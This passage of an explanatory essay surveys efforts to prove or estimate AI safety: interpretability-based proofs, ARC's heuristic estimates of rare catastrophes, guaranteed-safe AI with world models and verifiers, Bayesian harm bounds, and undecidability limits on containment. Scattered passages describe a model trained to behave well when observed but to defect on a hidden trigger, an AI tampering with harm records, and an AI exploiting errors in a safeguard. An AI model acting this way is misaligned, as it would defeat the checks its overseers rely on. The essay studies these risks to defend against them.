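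α,β-CROWN settled every question about these classifiers and their boxes, but the boxes match the meaning of sentences only roughly. A counterexample might be a point that corresponds to no sentence at all. Conversely, a rewording that nobody generated might fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The bridging premise is that the box contains the ways people will really ask the question. Researchers can test it by collecting new questions and seeing where they land.

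A whole language model has too many possible inputs to try one by one, even if prompts are limited to ten word-pieces. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may, in the worst case, have to try every input in the set being checked. A practical proof needs a set with a compact description, such as all strings that fit a certain pattern, and a way to reason about the whole set at once.

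The forbidden outputs are even harder to specify, because nobody has a precise definition of "deceptive". A list of forbidden sentences would not work, since "the bridge is safe" may be honest in one conversation and deceptive in another, depending on the state of the bridge, what the system has inferred about it, and what the reader will conclude. A developer could train a second network to detect deception and try to prove that it never flags the first network's outputs. That would be a proper specification, but the proof would show only that the detector stays silent, and someone would still have to measure how often it misses deception.

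### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Knowing how a network works may help to prove properties that people can specify. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it runs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned such explanations into proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers with one attention layer to pick the largest number in a short sequence, then proved lower bounds on the networks' accuracy.

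The most direct way to prove a claim about the network is to run it on every possible sequence. For sequences of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, that takes about 17 million runs. The result is exact, but each additional position in the sequence multiplies the number of runs by 64.

A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the network works. Roughly, the attention layer gives the most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. If it follows from the weights that a large number always attracts much more attention than a smaller one, the proof can cover a huge group of sequences at once, without running the network on each of them.

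Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed lower accuracy, so a network that was almost always right might have a much lower proven accuracy. More faithful explanations of the network gave tighter guarantees, meaning ones closer to its actual accuracy. Proof length and tightness are therefore a useful measure of understanding, since a vague or wrong explanation will not support a proof that is both short and tight.

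The main obstacle was unstructured noise. A trained network's weights contain the useful pattern plus a remainder that looks random. When the network runs, the random-looking parts mostly cancel out. A short proof cannot cover each part separately, so it has to bound them as if they all pushed in the worst direction, and these worst-case errors add up at every step. For a deep network, the proof might end up guaranteeing nothing.

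Later work extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that had learned to combine permutations. For somewhat under half of them, it proved at least 95% accuracy in about a third of the time needed to try every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) showed that a layer of ReLUs inside a transformer approximates an integral. Both are advances, but on tasks that people could also check exhaustively.

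*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a much larger model, GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. It aimed to guarantee that the predicted next word-piece stays the same when the numbers representing the input words change slightly. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it wrongly approved some cases. With a factor of 2, sampling inputs revealed no wrong approvals in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but the share of approved cases fell from 54% to 40% at one size of change. The factor of 2 is justified by the lack of sampled counterexamples, so this part of the guarantee is a test result. The guarantee also covers only small changes to the numbers representing the input, and real edits replace whole words, which usually changes those numbers much more.

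### Estimates that assume the noise is random

If the leftover noise in the weights behaves randomly, a proof loses a lot of accuracy by assuming the worst case. Presuming that the noise is random could let most of it cancel and give a much more accurate figure. The result would no longer be a guarantee but a heuristic argument, meaning an estimate deduced from a system's structure using explicit but unproved assumptions, such as independence.

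The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to use heuristic arguments to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose a detector labels a model's output "catastrophic" only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18. Estimating this probability by running the model on random inputs would take about 10^18 samples, while estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about 3 million in total.

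Three million samples is a bare minimum, since a one-in-a-million event will appear only about once in a million samples. Estimating each probability to within about 10% would take around 300 million samples in total, which is still billions of times fewer than 10^18. This reduction depends entirely on the assumption that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be 10^−6, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

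The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that unexamined cases resemble the examined ones. A mechanistic estimate is therefore different from sampling with fewer samples. ARC has no formal definition of the term, but its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates it with a problem about prime factors. The number 10 = 2 × 5 has an even number of prime factors, and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has an odd number. Each number with an even count gets a score of +1, and each number with an odd count gets −1. The problem is to find the average score of the numbers up to 2^30, or about a billion.

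Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers at random and finds 480 even counts and 520 odd ones, so the scores add up to −40. The sampling estimate is −40/1,000, or −0.04, on the assumption that the checked numbers are representative. The mechanistic estimate is based on the presumption that even and odd counts are equally common and that one number's score carries no information about another's. The checked scores therefore correct the total only for those 1,000 numbers, and the estimate is −40/2^30, or about −0.00000004.

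The mechanistic estimate is much closer. If the scores were independent coin flips, the sum of the first *N* would typically be around the square root of *N* in size, which makes the average about 0.00003 when *N* is 2^30. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed, implies that the sum grows no faster than roughly the square root of *N*. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude in November 2026, and Lean's community certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A theorem therefore now supports the small imbalance that the heuristic argument predicted, but not the whole argument. ARC's essay suggests that the independence of the scores would also follow from the Riemann hypothesis, but the hypothesis limits only their sum, and scores can have a small sum while being related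 in other ways.

The same scores show how testing can mislead. In 1919 the mathematician George Pólya conjectured that, from 2 onward, even counts never pull ahead of odd ones. The conjecture holds up to 906,150,256 and fails at the next number. Testing the first 900 million cases would have turned up no exception, whereas the comparison with coin flips suggests that even counts should eventually take the lead.

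### When a heuristic estimate is badly wrong

A presumption of independence can be false, and a proof would have revealed that. ARC admits that the estimator in its own example "could have terrible performance". But it argues that if the scores are not independent, some structure must explain why, and someone could improve the estimate by describing that structure to the estimator as advice. ARC calls the underlying idea, that surprising patterns have reasons, the no-coincidence principle.

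This reply is plausible for many mathematical problems, but even if a correction exists, people still have to find it and know that they have not missed another. They could check the estimate for the billion numbers above against a full count, but nobody can take enough samples to notice that an estimate of 10^−18 should have been 10^−9.

The risk is greater for trained networks than for prime numbers, because training selects the weights. Training that rewards good behaviour under observation could produce a model whose bad behaviours are linked in ways that are hard to see. ARC shares this worry and is willing to learn about the outside world from samples, but not about the model, because training may have optimised the model to fool people.

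These estimates also require more trust than proofs do. Lean's kernel rejects a bad proof no matter who wrote it, but ARC does not require its estimators to check whether the advice is true. ARC expects to rely instead on a trustworthy process for producing the advice during training. Until such a process exists, an estimate of 10^−18 means roughly that nobody has found a reason for the probability to be higher. That is weaker than a proven upper bound, but it is more than a million samples without a failure can establish.

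### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted the standard that its estimators should do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computing. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for anything sampling can estimate about a network, some mechanistic method can meet this standard if it is given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. The explanation may be about as large as the network, and no human needs to understand it.

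To make this precise, Alignment Research Center researchers split the network's input into a context *c* and a remainder *x*. For each context, let *A*(*c*) be the network's true average output over all *x*, let *V*(*c*) be the variance of that output, and let *G*(*c*) be the mechanistic estimate of *A*(*c*). The principle requires that

average over *c* of (*G*(*c*) − *A*(*c*))² ≤ ε² × average over *c* of *V*(*c*)

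while using about as much computing as 1/ε² runs of the network. The right-hand side is the squared error to expect from averaging 1/ε² random samples. With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator has to be as accurate as 10,000 samples without costing much more.

The contexts prevent the explanation from simply containing the answer, as it could if there were only one number to estimate. A limited explanation cannot list the answers for every possible context, so it has to capture something general about the network.

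ARC treats matching sampling as a step toward estimating events that sampling would never reveal. It reasons that a mechanistic method can at best match sampling on a network with no structure, because there is little to exploit. A method that matches sampling even there should do much better on a trained network, which has a lot of structure.

### Random networks, and what is missing for trained ones

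In May 2026, ARC published a case in which its approach works. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of individual multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The networks had random weights, as they do before training, and their inputs came from a normal distribution.

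The method starts with a summary of the input distribution instead of running inputs through the network. The summary consists of the average of each value, how much it varies, and how the values vary together. The method uses this summary and the weights to calculate an approximate summary for the next layer, and repeats this until it reaches the output. More detailed summaries, which include relationships among three or four values at a time, give more accurate results but take more computation.

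Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers units that compute polynomials, but the experiments used ReLUs. On networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on other steps.

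The method did especially well on rare events. For networks with four hidden layers, the researchers estimated how often an output would exceed a threshold, using about as much computing as 5,695 samples would take. The typical error was below 30% even for events as rare as about one in 570,000. With the same amount of computing, sampling would almost always find no such event, giving an estimated probability of zero.

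The theorem proves that the estimates are accurate on average over random weights, but it gives no bound for any one network. Applying it to a particular trained network means assuming that the network resembles a typical random one, and training is designed to make that false. When the researchers used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect it was less efficient because the guarantees apply only to random networks, not to partly trained ones.

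Earlier experiments on trained language models went less well. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) described tests on transformers with one to four layers, where the "catastrophe" was the model giving a particular word, such as "tree", as its top prediction. These events had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and the estimators could use only about as much computing as 100,000 runs of the model. The best method that used the model's internal values did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which picks inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for having done so.

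Importance sampling still needs to find inputs that trigger the event. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers in an earlier year may be unable to write news articles that convince it. But they could fill in details such as the president's name at random, and a tiny fraction of the resulting articles would convince the model. An estimator that traced the model's internal checks might then detect the danger even if no one produced such an article.

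To do this for a real model, ARC would first need a way to find the structure that training has added. It plans to watch the training process and record structure as it appears, partly because cryptographers believe a program's workings can be hidden from anyone who inspects the finished program. In 2025 its researchers made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the output weights were trained. Work on the more general problem is much less advanced. In its essay, ARC says it does not yet have one non-trivial example of finding and using structure that it fully understands.

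An estimator also lacks two things that must come from outside the network. The first is a mathematical definition of the catastrophe. ARC has mostly assumed that someone can supply one, perhaps as a slow but reliable detector. The second is a description of the inputs the model will receive. No analysis of the weights can reveal how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, so someone has to measure it. If the measurements miss a kind of request that later becomes common, the estimated risk may be far too low even if the analysis of the network is perfect.

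## Safety guarantees that depend on a model of the world

A proof about a trained network covers which outputs follow from which inputs, but whether an output harms anyone depends on what happens outside the computer. The command "open valve 3" may be harmless today but flood a building tomorrow if a plumber has removed a pipe. Proving anything about such consequences requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. The most ambitious proposals for provably safe AI depend on having a good one.

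### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known proposal, which has three parts: a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system meets the specification, assuming the world behaves as the model describes.

Suppose an AI system proposes settings for the generators in a power grid. The world model describes how the grid's frequency and the load on each line respond to the settings, and the specification sets limits on both. The verifier approves a proposal only if it can establish that the grid will stay within the limits, or that the probability of exceeding them is small enough. Nobody has to understand how the AI chose the settings. Dalrymple and colleagues think checking proposals this way may be easier than making the AI understandable,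 because the rules of a domain can be much simpler than the skill of acting well in it. The rules of chess, for example, are far simpler than a program that plays chess well.

The guarantee is conditional. If the world model is right, the probability of violating the specification is at most *p*. The model has to cover every effect of the system that matters to the specification. A proof that no power line overloads may not hold on hot days if the model leaves out how heat reduces the load a line can carry.

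The definition also admits evidence weaker than a proof, such as an estimate of the risk that becomes reliable only as the computer runs for longer and longer. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Grade | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | none | no quantitative guarantee |
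| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | human judges rate the system | ad hoc tests |
| 2 | machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | plain language that a black-box AI interprets | a standard set of tests |
| 3 | causal models that human experts have fully audited | hand-written, for limited properties | test templates with random details |
| 4 | models with a proof that they fit the laws of physics | logic, with neural networks linking some concepts to physical states | black-box fuzzing |
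| 5 | none, because the specification covers all possible worlds | parts written by AI and audited by people | fuzzing that also uses internal states |
| 6 | | hand-written, for comprehensive properties | a search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | everything people might want, in all contexts | grades 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | grade 7, plus a limit on what remains unchecked after a finite time |
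| 9 | | | a sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | grade 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier of at least grade 8. Designers can mix grades within one system, for example by modelling sensors rigorously and human behaviour loosely. But if a grade 9 proof relies on a grade 1 simulator, its conclusion applies only to the simulator.

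### If the model is wrong

Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most one in a billion if the world model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. If it is wrong, the proof sets no limit, so the probability of harm could be anything up to 1. Overall:

probability of harm ≤ 0.99 × 10^−9 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

The guaranteed limit on risk in the world is therefore only about 1%, which is ten million times higher than the limit in the model. A proof a thousand times stronger would still leave it at about 1%. The real risk may be lower, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, but the proof can't show that. The 1% is a judgement based on evidence, and no theorem about the model can provide it.

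Errors in the model also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system with a perfect proof will stay safe for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For ε = 0.001, that lower bound is about 99% after 10 steps but only 37% after 1,000. They suggest approving a system for a limited time and shutting it down unless it passes verification again. But a hundred 10-step approvals still add up to 1,000 steps, so this helps only if people check or improve the model between approvals.

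Another remedy is to use many models at once. In the formal version of the proposal, a world model can return a set of probability distributions for each situation and action, and the verifier must show that the system is safe under all of them. A model of a person, for instance, could allow a range of behaviours without assigning probabilities to them.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, stresses that such a model does not have to be exact. It can put a limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. But it must be a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the real system might do, and perhaps more. The bridging premise is then that the truth lies within the model's limits, which is often much easier to believe than that the model is exactly right.

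A system has to act more cautiously when its model allows for a wider range of behaviour. Suppose a model lets a pedestrian move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. Someone standing 1.5 metres from a car's path could then be in front of it within half a second, so a self-driving car with this model would have to drive very slowly past every busy pavement. If the modellers narrow the limits to let the car drive normally, a pedestrian may one day exceed them. Interval arithmetic is also overcautious when used to bound the outputs of neural networks.

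The proposal also includes monitoring and a trusted backup. Ammann describes a design with an advanced controller and a simpler, more conservative one. The verifier has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety. If it can't show this, the simpler controller takes over. The verifier therefore doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller will be safe forever.

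If monitoring catches nine in ten dangerous modelling errors early enough, the 1% in the example falls to about 0.1%. But someone has to measure how many errors it catches, and they can only test it on errors that people have thought of.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that he likes formal verification but that many papers about it "substantially over-claim". He also favours monitoring, but has remarked that it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. This is a fair objection to the word "guaranteed", but a weaker one to the proposal itself, because the guarantee is conditional and monitoring checks whether its conditions hold.

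### Bounding harm over many hypotheses

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and another co-author of the proposal, wants a machine to learn the set of models from data. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues explain the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. The average of the members' predictions could understate the probability of harm, but the highest prediction is never lower than the true probability.

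The method weights each theory by how plausible it is. The starting weights, called priors, are chosen in advance, and Bayes' rule then raises the weight of theories that predict the data well. The method sorts the theories by weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all the heavier ones. It then takes the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives for an action, and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

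Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the true probability of harm never exceeds this number, at any time and for any action. The data can depend on what the AI did earlier. Here is a small example with three theories:

| Theory | Current weight | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 |
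| B | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.9 |

The weighted average is about 3.5%. With α = 0.05, the method keeps A and B and drops C, so it returns 20%. But if the true theory's prior was 0.1, this α gives only about 50% confidence. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.005. The method then also keeps C and returns 90%.

The theorem requires the true theory to be among the candidates, with a prior above zero. Someone must also choose α without knowing which theory is true, and therefore without knowing its prior. With a billion equally likely candidates, 95% confidence would require α to be below 5 × 10^−11, and the method would have to take some very unlikely theories into account. There is still a risk that the model is wrong, either because no candidate is right or because the true one started with a lower prior than people assumed.

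A related theorem assumes that the data are independent samples from a fixed source. With enough data, the weight concentrates on the true theory, and it is sufficient to look at the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. The theorem does not give the amount of data needed, and Bengio and colleagues call the assumption of independent data unrealistic.

One test of the method used a toy problem with ten possible actions, in which an action "exploded" if its reward was too high. With α close to 0, the safeguard blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked very little, and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it did about as well as averaging the theories. The true theory was deliberately included among the 1,024 candidates, and the computer could calculate every weight exactly. For realistic problems,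 a neural network would have to estimate the weights, and an AI proposing actions might learn to exploit errors in those estimates.

The records of past harm may also be unreliable. Two theories might agree about everything except that one predicts harm and the other predicts *recorded* harm. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories fit the data equally well. If an AI could tamper with the records, a harmful action might count as safe under the second theory. With a small enough α, the method keeps both theories, so it could block the first act of tampering, provided that tampering counts as harm under the true theory.

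*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) uses a similar safeguard for an AI that only makes predictions. People define the harmful event, and the safeguard withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of that event too far above what they would be if the AI stayed silent. This treats silence as the safe option, so the threshold needs a separate analysis if silence is risky, as it might be for a system that warns of earthquakes.

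### Proofs about the equipment around an AI

An alternative is to model less of the world. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes proofs about the equipment that a dangerous AI would need. Its "provable contracts" are secure hardware that lets a device act only after checking that formal conditions hold. A graphics chip might run only programs that come with a proof of compliance, and a DNA synthesiser might reject any order without the right authorisation. Further contracts would control who can change the rules. In the paper's example of a terrorist group trying to make and release a virus, these checks could stop the group at the design software, the chips, the synthesiser or the drones.

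Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only mathematical proof can provide guaranteed control. A theorem of Kurt Gödel's implies, roughly, that if a safety property of a finite machine has no proof, there is some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way. This is correct for a machine with exact rules, because checking every possible state would be a proof, although perhaps an impossibly long one. But the theorem applies to a mathematical description of the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this problem, and their open challenges include bounding the error made by treating a physical device as a computation, and proving that a device would detect every physically possible attempt to tamper with it.

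They expect the powerful AI systems people eventually deploy will generally be ordinary verified code, not neural networks. Neural networks would probably help discover the algorithms and write the code and its proofs. Tegmark's *Provably Safe AI* reports that networks wrote code with a machine-checked proof in 82% of attempts in the language Dafny and 27% in Lean. Converting everything a language model can do into verified code would be a much bigger task.

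### Can anyone build good enough models?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of both proposals, thinks they ask far too much of the models. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. To prove that an AI system will not cause some physical harm, people need complete and precise rules for the processes that could lead to it.
2. Nobody has such rules for biology or human behaviour.
3. Even with the rules, people would need detailed data about the starting conditions, which nobody can collect.
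4. Even a valid proof would be about a machine on paper, and it is very hard to establish that a real machine matches it.
5. So formal verification will not give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near future.

Dickson's example of the gap between symbols and the world is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally checked its landing software for internal faults, but not the landing itself. By his figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

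Omohundro replies that physicists do have complete rules for everyday conditions, namely the standard model of particle physics and general relativity. Even if that is right, nobody can calculate a person's behaviour from particle physics, so the reply helps little with the hard cases. His better reply is that engineers build bridges from tested equations and design rules, and those bridges often last for centuries. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced failures to under 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that imperfect models can make things much safer. But the 0.4% is an observed failure rate, which is the kind of estimate Dickson accepts, and a hostile AI might search for weak points, which a river does not do.

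Ammann rejects the first premise because a safety proof needs limits that are true, and these can be much simpler than complete rules. This also weakens the premise about starting conditions. Dickson notes that mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. That much detail would be needed to predict exactly what a person will do next, but often not to show that some quantity stays below a threshold. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But, as she acknowledges, it has no certified limit on its error. The robot therefore shows that a crude model can support good performance, but not that it can support a guarantee.

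Ammann suggests using tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system to check that the proof matches a real machine. These could show that nobody has swapped the software, but not that every chip left the factory without a defect or a hidden back door, so Dickson is right that people would still have to inspect the equipment. Users of a chatbot on someone else's server would also have to trust the inspectors.

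Dickson also doubted that AI would help with modelling and specification before it became superhuman. AI has since become very good at proofs, as the millions of lines about Signal and the open-source libraries show, but he had already expected progress there. AI-written descriptions of programs match the real code poorly, which supports his doubt, since programs are much easier to describe than people or cells.

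Hatfield-Dodds has a different complaint, that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but powerful general-purpose AI when arguing that it is necessary. Ammann partly agrees. She doesn't think the approach can make a chatbot safe, because natural language is too open-ended, and she doesn't think it suits problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, and argues that many narrow applications could together make society much harder to attack. This is a reasonable case for the research, but the approach she describes is far from a general method for making advanced AI safe.

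### A power grid and a DNA sequence

Omohundro points out that people can prove things about a physical system without simulating it, and gives the example of a weight on a spring. If the spring pulls the weight back with a force *kx* when it is a distance *x* from rest, the total energy

*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²

stays constant, where *m* is the weight's mass and *v* its speed. The first term can't be negative, so *x* can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*), however long the weight swings. Friction only lowers the energy, so the limit holds even if nobody knows how much friction there is. It fails if someone kicks the weight, which the model doesn't allow for.

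One way to prove that a controller will return a power grid to a stable state is to find a quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that is low when the grid is stable and higher when it is disturbed, and then prove that the controller always brings it down. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, warns that if the controller is a neural network, finding a neat formula for this function may not be feasible. She suggests training a second network to represent it. Finding a suitable network may take a great deal of computing, but checking it takes much less, and the checker can stay small enough to trust.

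The grid proof would still assume that demand and equipment failures stay within certain ranges and that the sensors work. These assumptions are reasonable because engineers know the equations and can measure most of the relevant quantities continuously. Human behaviour affects the grid mostly through total demand, in which individual choices largely average out. If the model starts to fail, the measurements may show it in time for a backup controller to act.

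Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues include this among their examples, with a world model that covers "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology". Dickson answers that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating the human body's about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

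Ammann thinks this asks for too much precision. She argues that one could show that a virus cannot infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. This would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a body. She says even this check is beyond current abilities. It also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions that someone could insert DNA directly into human cells, and the specification that Dalrymple and colleagues propose also covers toxic chemicals. Proving a sequence harmless would require a complete list of such routes, and biology provides no way to know that a list is complete. Monitoring is also less useful here, because an error might go unnoticed until someone gets sick.

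Omohundro says that he and Tegmark never proposed to have a machine decide which sequences are safe. They assume a list of permitted sequences, perhaps from a biosafety board, and want a proof that the synthesiser makes nothing else. But their 2023 paper describes design software that would hold back any design not "provably safe for humans", so Dickson had some reason for his reading. It is much easier to prove that a synthesiser keeps to a list than that the sequences are safe, since the first claim is mainly about software and hardware. The board would still have to decide which sequences are safe, using experiments and experience.

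### ARIA's change of direction

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Its original aim, set out in a thesis in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The demonstration was meant to help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

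ARIA has since dropped two parts of this plan. One was machine-learning research to train AI systems for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary skills. ARIA moved the £18 million for this research to software tools for modelling and proof. The other was the hope for a timely international consensus on gatekeepers. In May 2026, Ammann, who now directs the programme, judged such a consensus less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

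Work on these guarantees is starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. An earlier American programme had shown that verified software could withstand determined attacks, even on a helicopter with people on board, but proofs for large systems took too much work at the time. Later targets include programs that run many tasks at once, hardware, medical devices, and controllers for energy and transport. For scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, Ammann suggests that the aim may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent.

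ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, not to a failure of world models. The large software proofs of autumn 2026 also suggest ARIA was right to expect general AI models to acquire the skills. Still, a firewall needs a much smaller world model than a power grid does. Its specification covers which data may pass, and its proof depends mostly on premises about computers, which engineers already know how to test.

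## Theorems about AI systems in general

Some theorems cover every program, or every agent of some idealised kind, rather than a single program such as a firewall. People cite them to argue that nobody will ever prove an advanced AI system safe, or that such a system will resist being switched off. A theorem applies to a real system only if that system meets its premises. Some recent papers also draw conclusions that do not follow from their own theorems.

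### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can predict, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Suppose someone had such a predictor. They could write a program G that takes a program's code and uses the predictor to check whether that program would stop when given its own code as input. If the prediction is "stops", G loops forever, and otherwise G stops. When G is given its own code, the prediction is wrong either way, so the predictor cannot exist.

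A perfect safety checker would amount to the same impossible predictor. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, made this argument about harm to humans, and it works equally well for leaking a file:

1. Suppose a checker correctly decides, for every program, whether it will ever send out a secret file.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then sends the file.
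3. The new program gets as far as sending the file only if T stops.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T stops on I.
5. No program can reveal this for every T and I, so the checker cannot exist.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. It applies to languages that can express every possible computation, as most ordinary programming languages could with unlimited memory. It does not cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines.

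The theorem rules out a method that is right about every program, but not proofs about particular programs. It also applies to the kind of open-source libraries that Claude verified in autumn 2026. A checker can also reject any program whose safety it cannot settle. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of eBPF, a system for adding small extensions to an operating system's kernel. Its verifier admits only extensions it can prove safe. The verifier is meant to be sound but is not complete, so it rejects some harmless extensions.

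Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that total containment of a superintelligent machine is impossible. They define containment as a procedure that blocks a program if it would harm people and otherwise lets it run. But people can also contain a program without predicting what it will do, as seL4's compartments show. A proof about a compartment covers only some of the program's effects, so a superintelligent system could still do harm through whatever channel people use to talk to it.

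Some short programs are hard to prove safe for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Pérez-Acle describes one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody knows. A similar program could be written for the Riemann hypothesis, which can be restated as a claim that every whole number passes a certain calculation. Nobody could have proved that program safe before November 2026, but the proof of the hypothesis now does so, and Rice's theorem did not prevent this.

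### Systems that always stop

The halting argument relies on programs that might run forever. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building AI systems that always stop. An ordinary neural network already stops, because it carries out a fixed list of calculations. Someone could in principle run it on every possible input and have a "judge" program check each output, so alignment, defined as satisfying the judge, is decidable.

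There are far too many inputs to try them all, as with the prompts of ten word pieces. Melo and colleagues suggest a limit of about 2^80 steps. Even at one step per input, that is only enough to try every input of 80 bits, or about ten characters of plain text.

They therefore prefer to run the judge while the system is in use and return a harmless default whenever the judge rejects an output. The filtered system then passes the judge's check on every input, no matter how the network behaves. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge, just as the hard part of an output filter is defining "dangerous".

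A language model may stop after a fixed number of word-pieces, but an agent can call the model repeatedly, so a guarantee that each call ends does not guarantee that the agent stops. A counter that ends the whole run after a set number of steps would fix this. Melo and colleagues also suggest a penalty that grows with running time until it outweighs any reward. The penalty would stop an agent only if the agent maximises its score, whereas ordinary code can enforce a counter on any agent.

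### A gatekeeper for programs written by AI

Pérez-Acle considers an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, which can read the code and has no time limit. A program must never perform a forbidden action, must publish the same output whichever of two values a secret has, and must eventually answer every request. The gatekeeper may approve or refuse a program only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The table shows what such evidence can establish.

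| Rule | Can it expose every violation? | Can it clear every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | yes | no |
| Never let the output depend on the secret | no | no |
| Always answer eventually | no | no |
| Any of these, judged on the first *T* steps only | yes | yes |

The gatekeeper can expose a forbidden action by running the program until the action occurs, but a run without the action does not prove that it will never occur. Popper made a similar point about swans, but here even reading the code does not remove the asymmetry. Leaks are harder to expose. If the program publishes more for one value of the secret than for the other, the gatekeeper may be unable to tell whether the run with the shorter output has finished publishing or is just slow.

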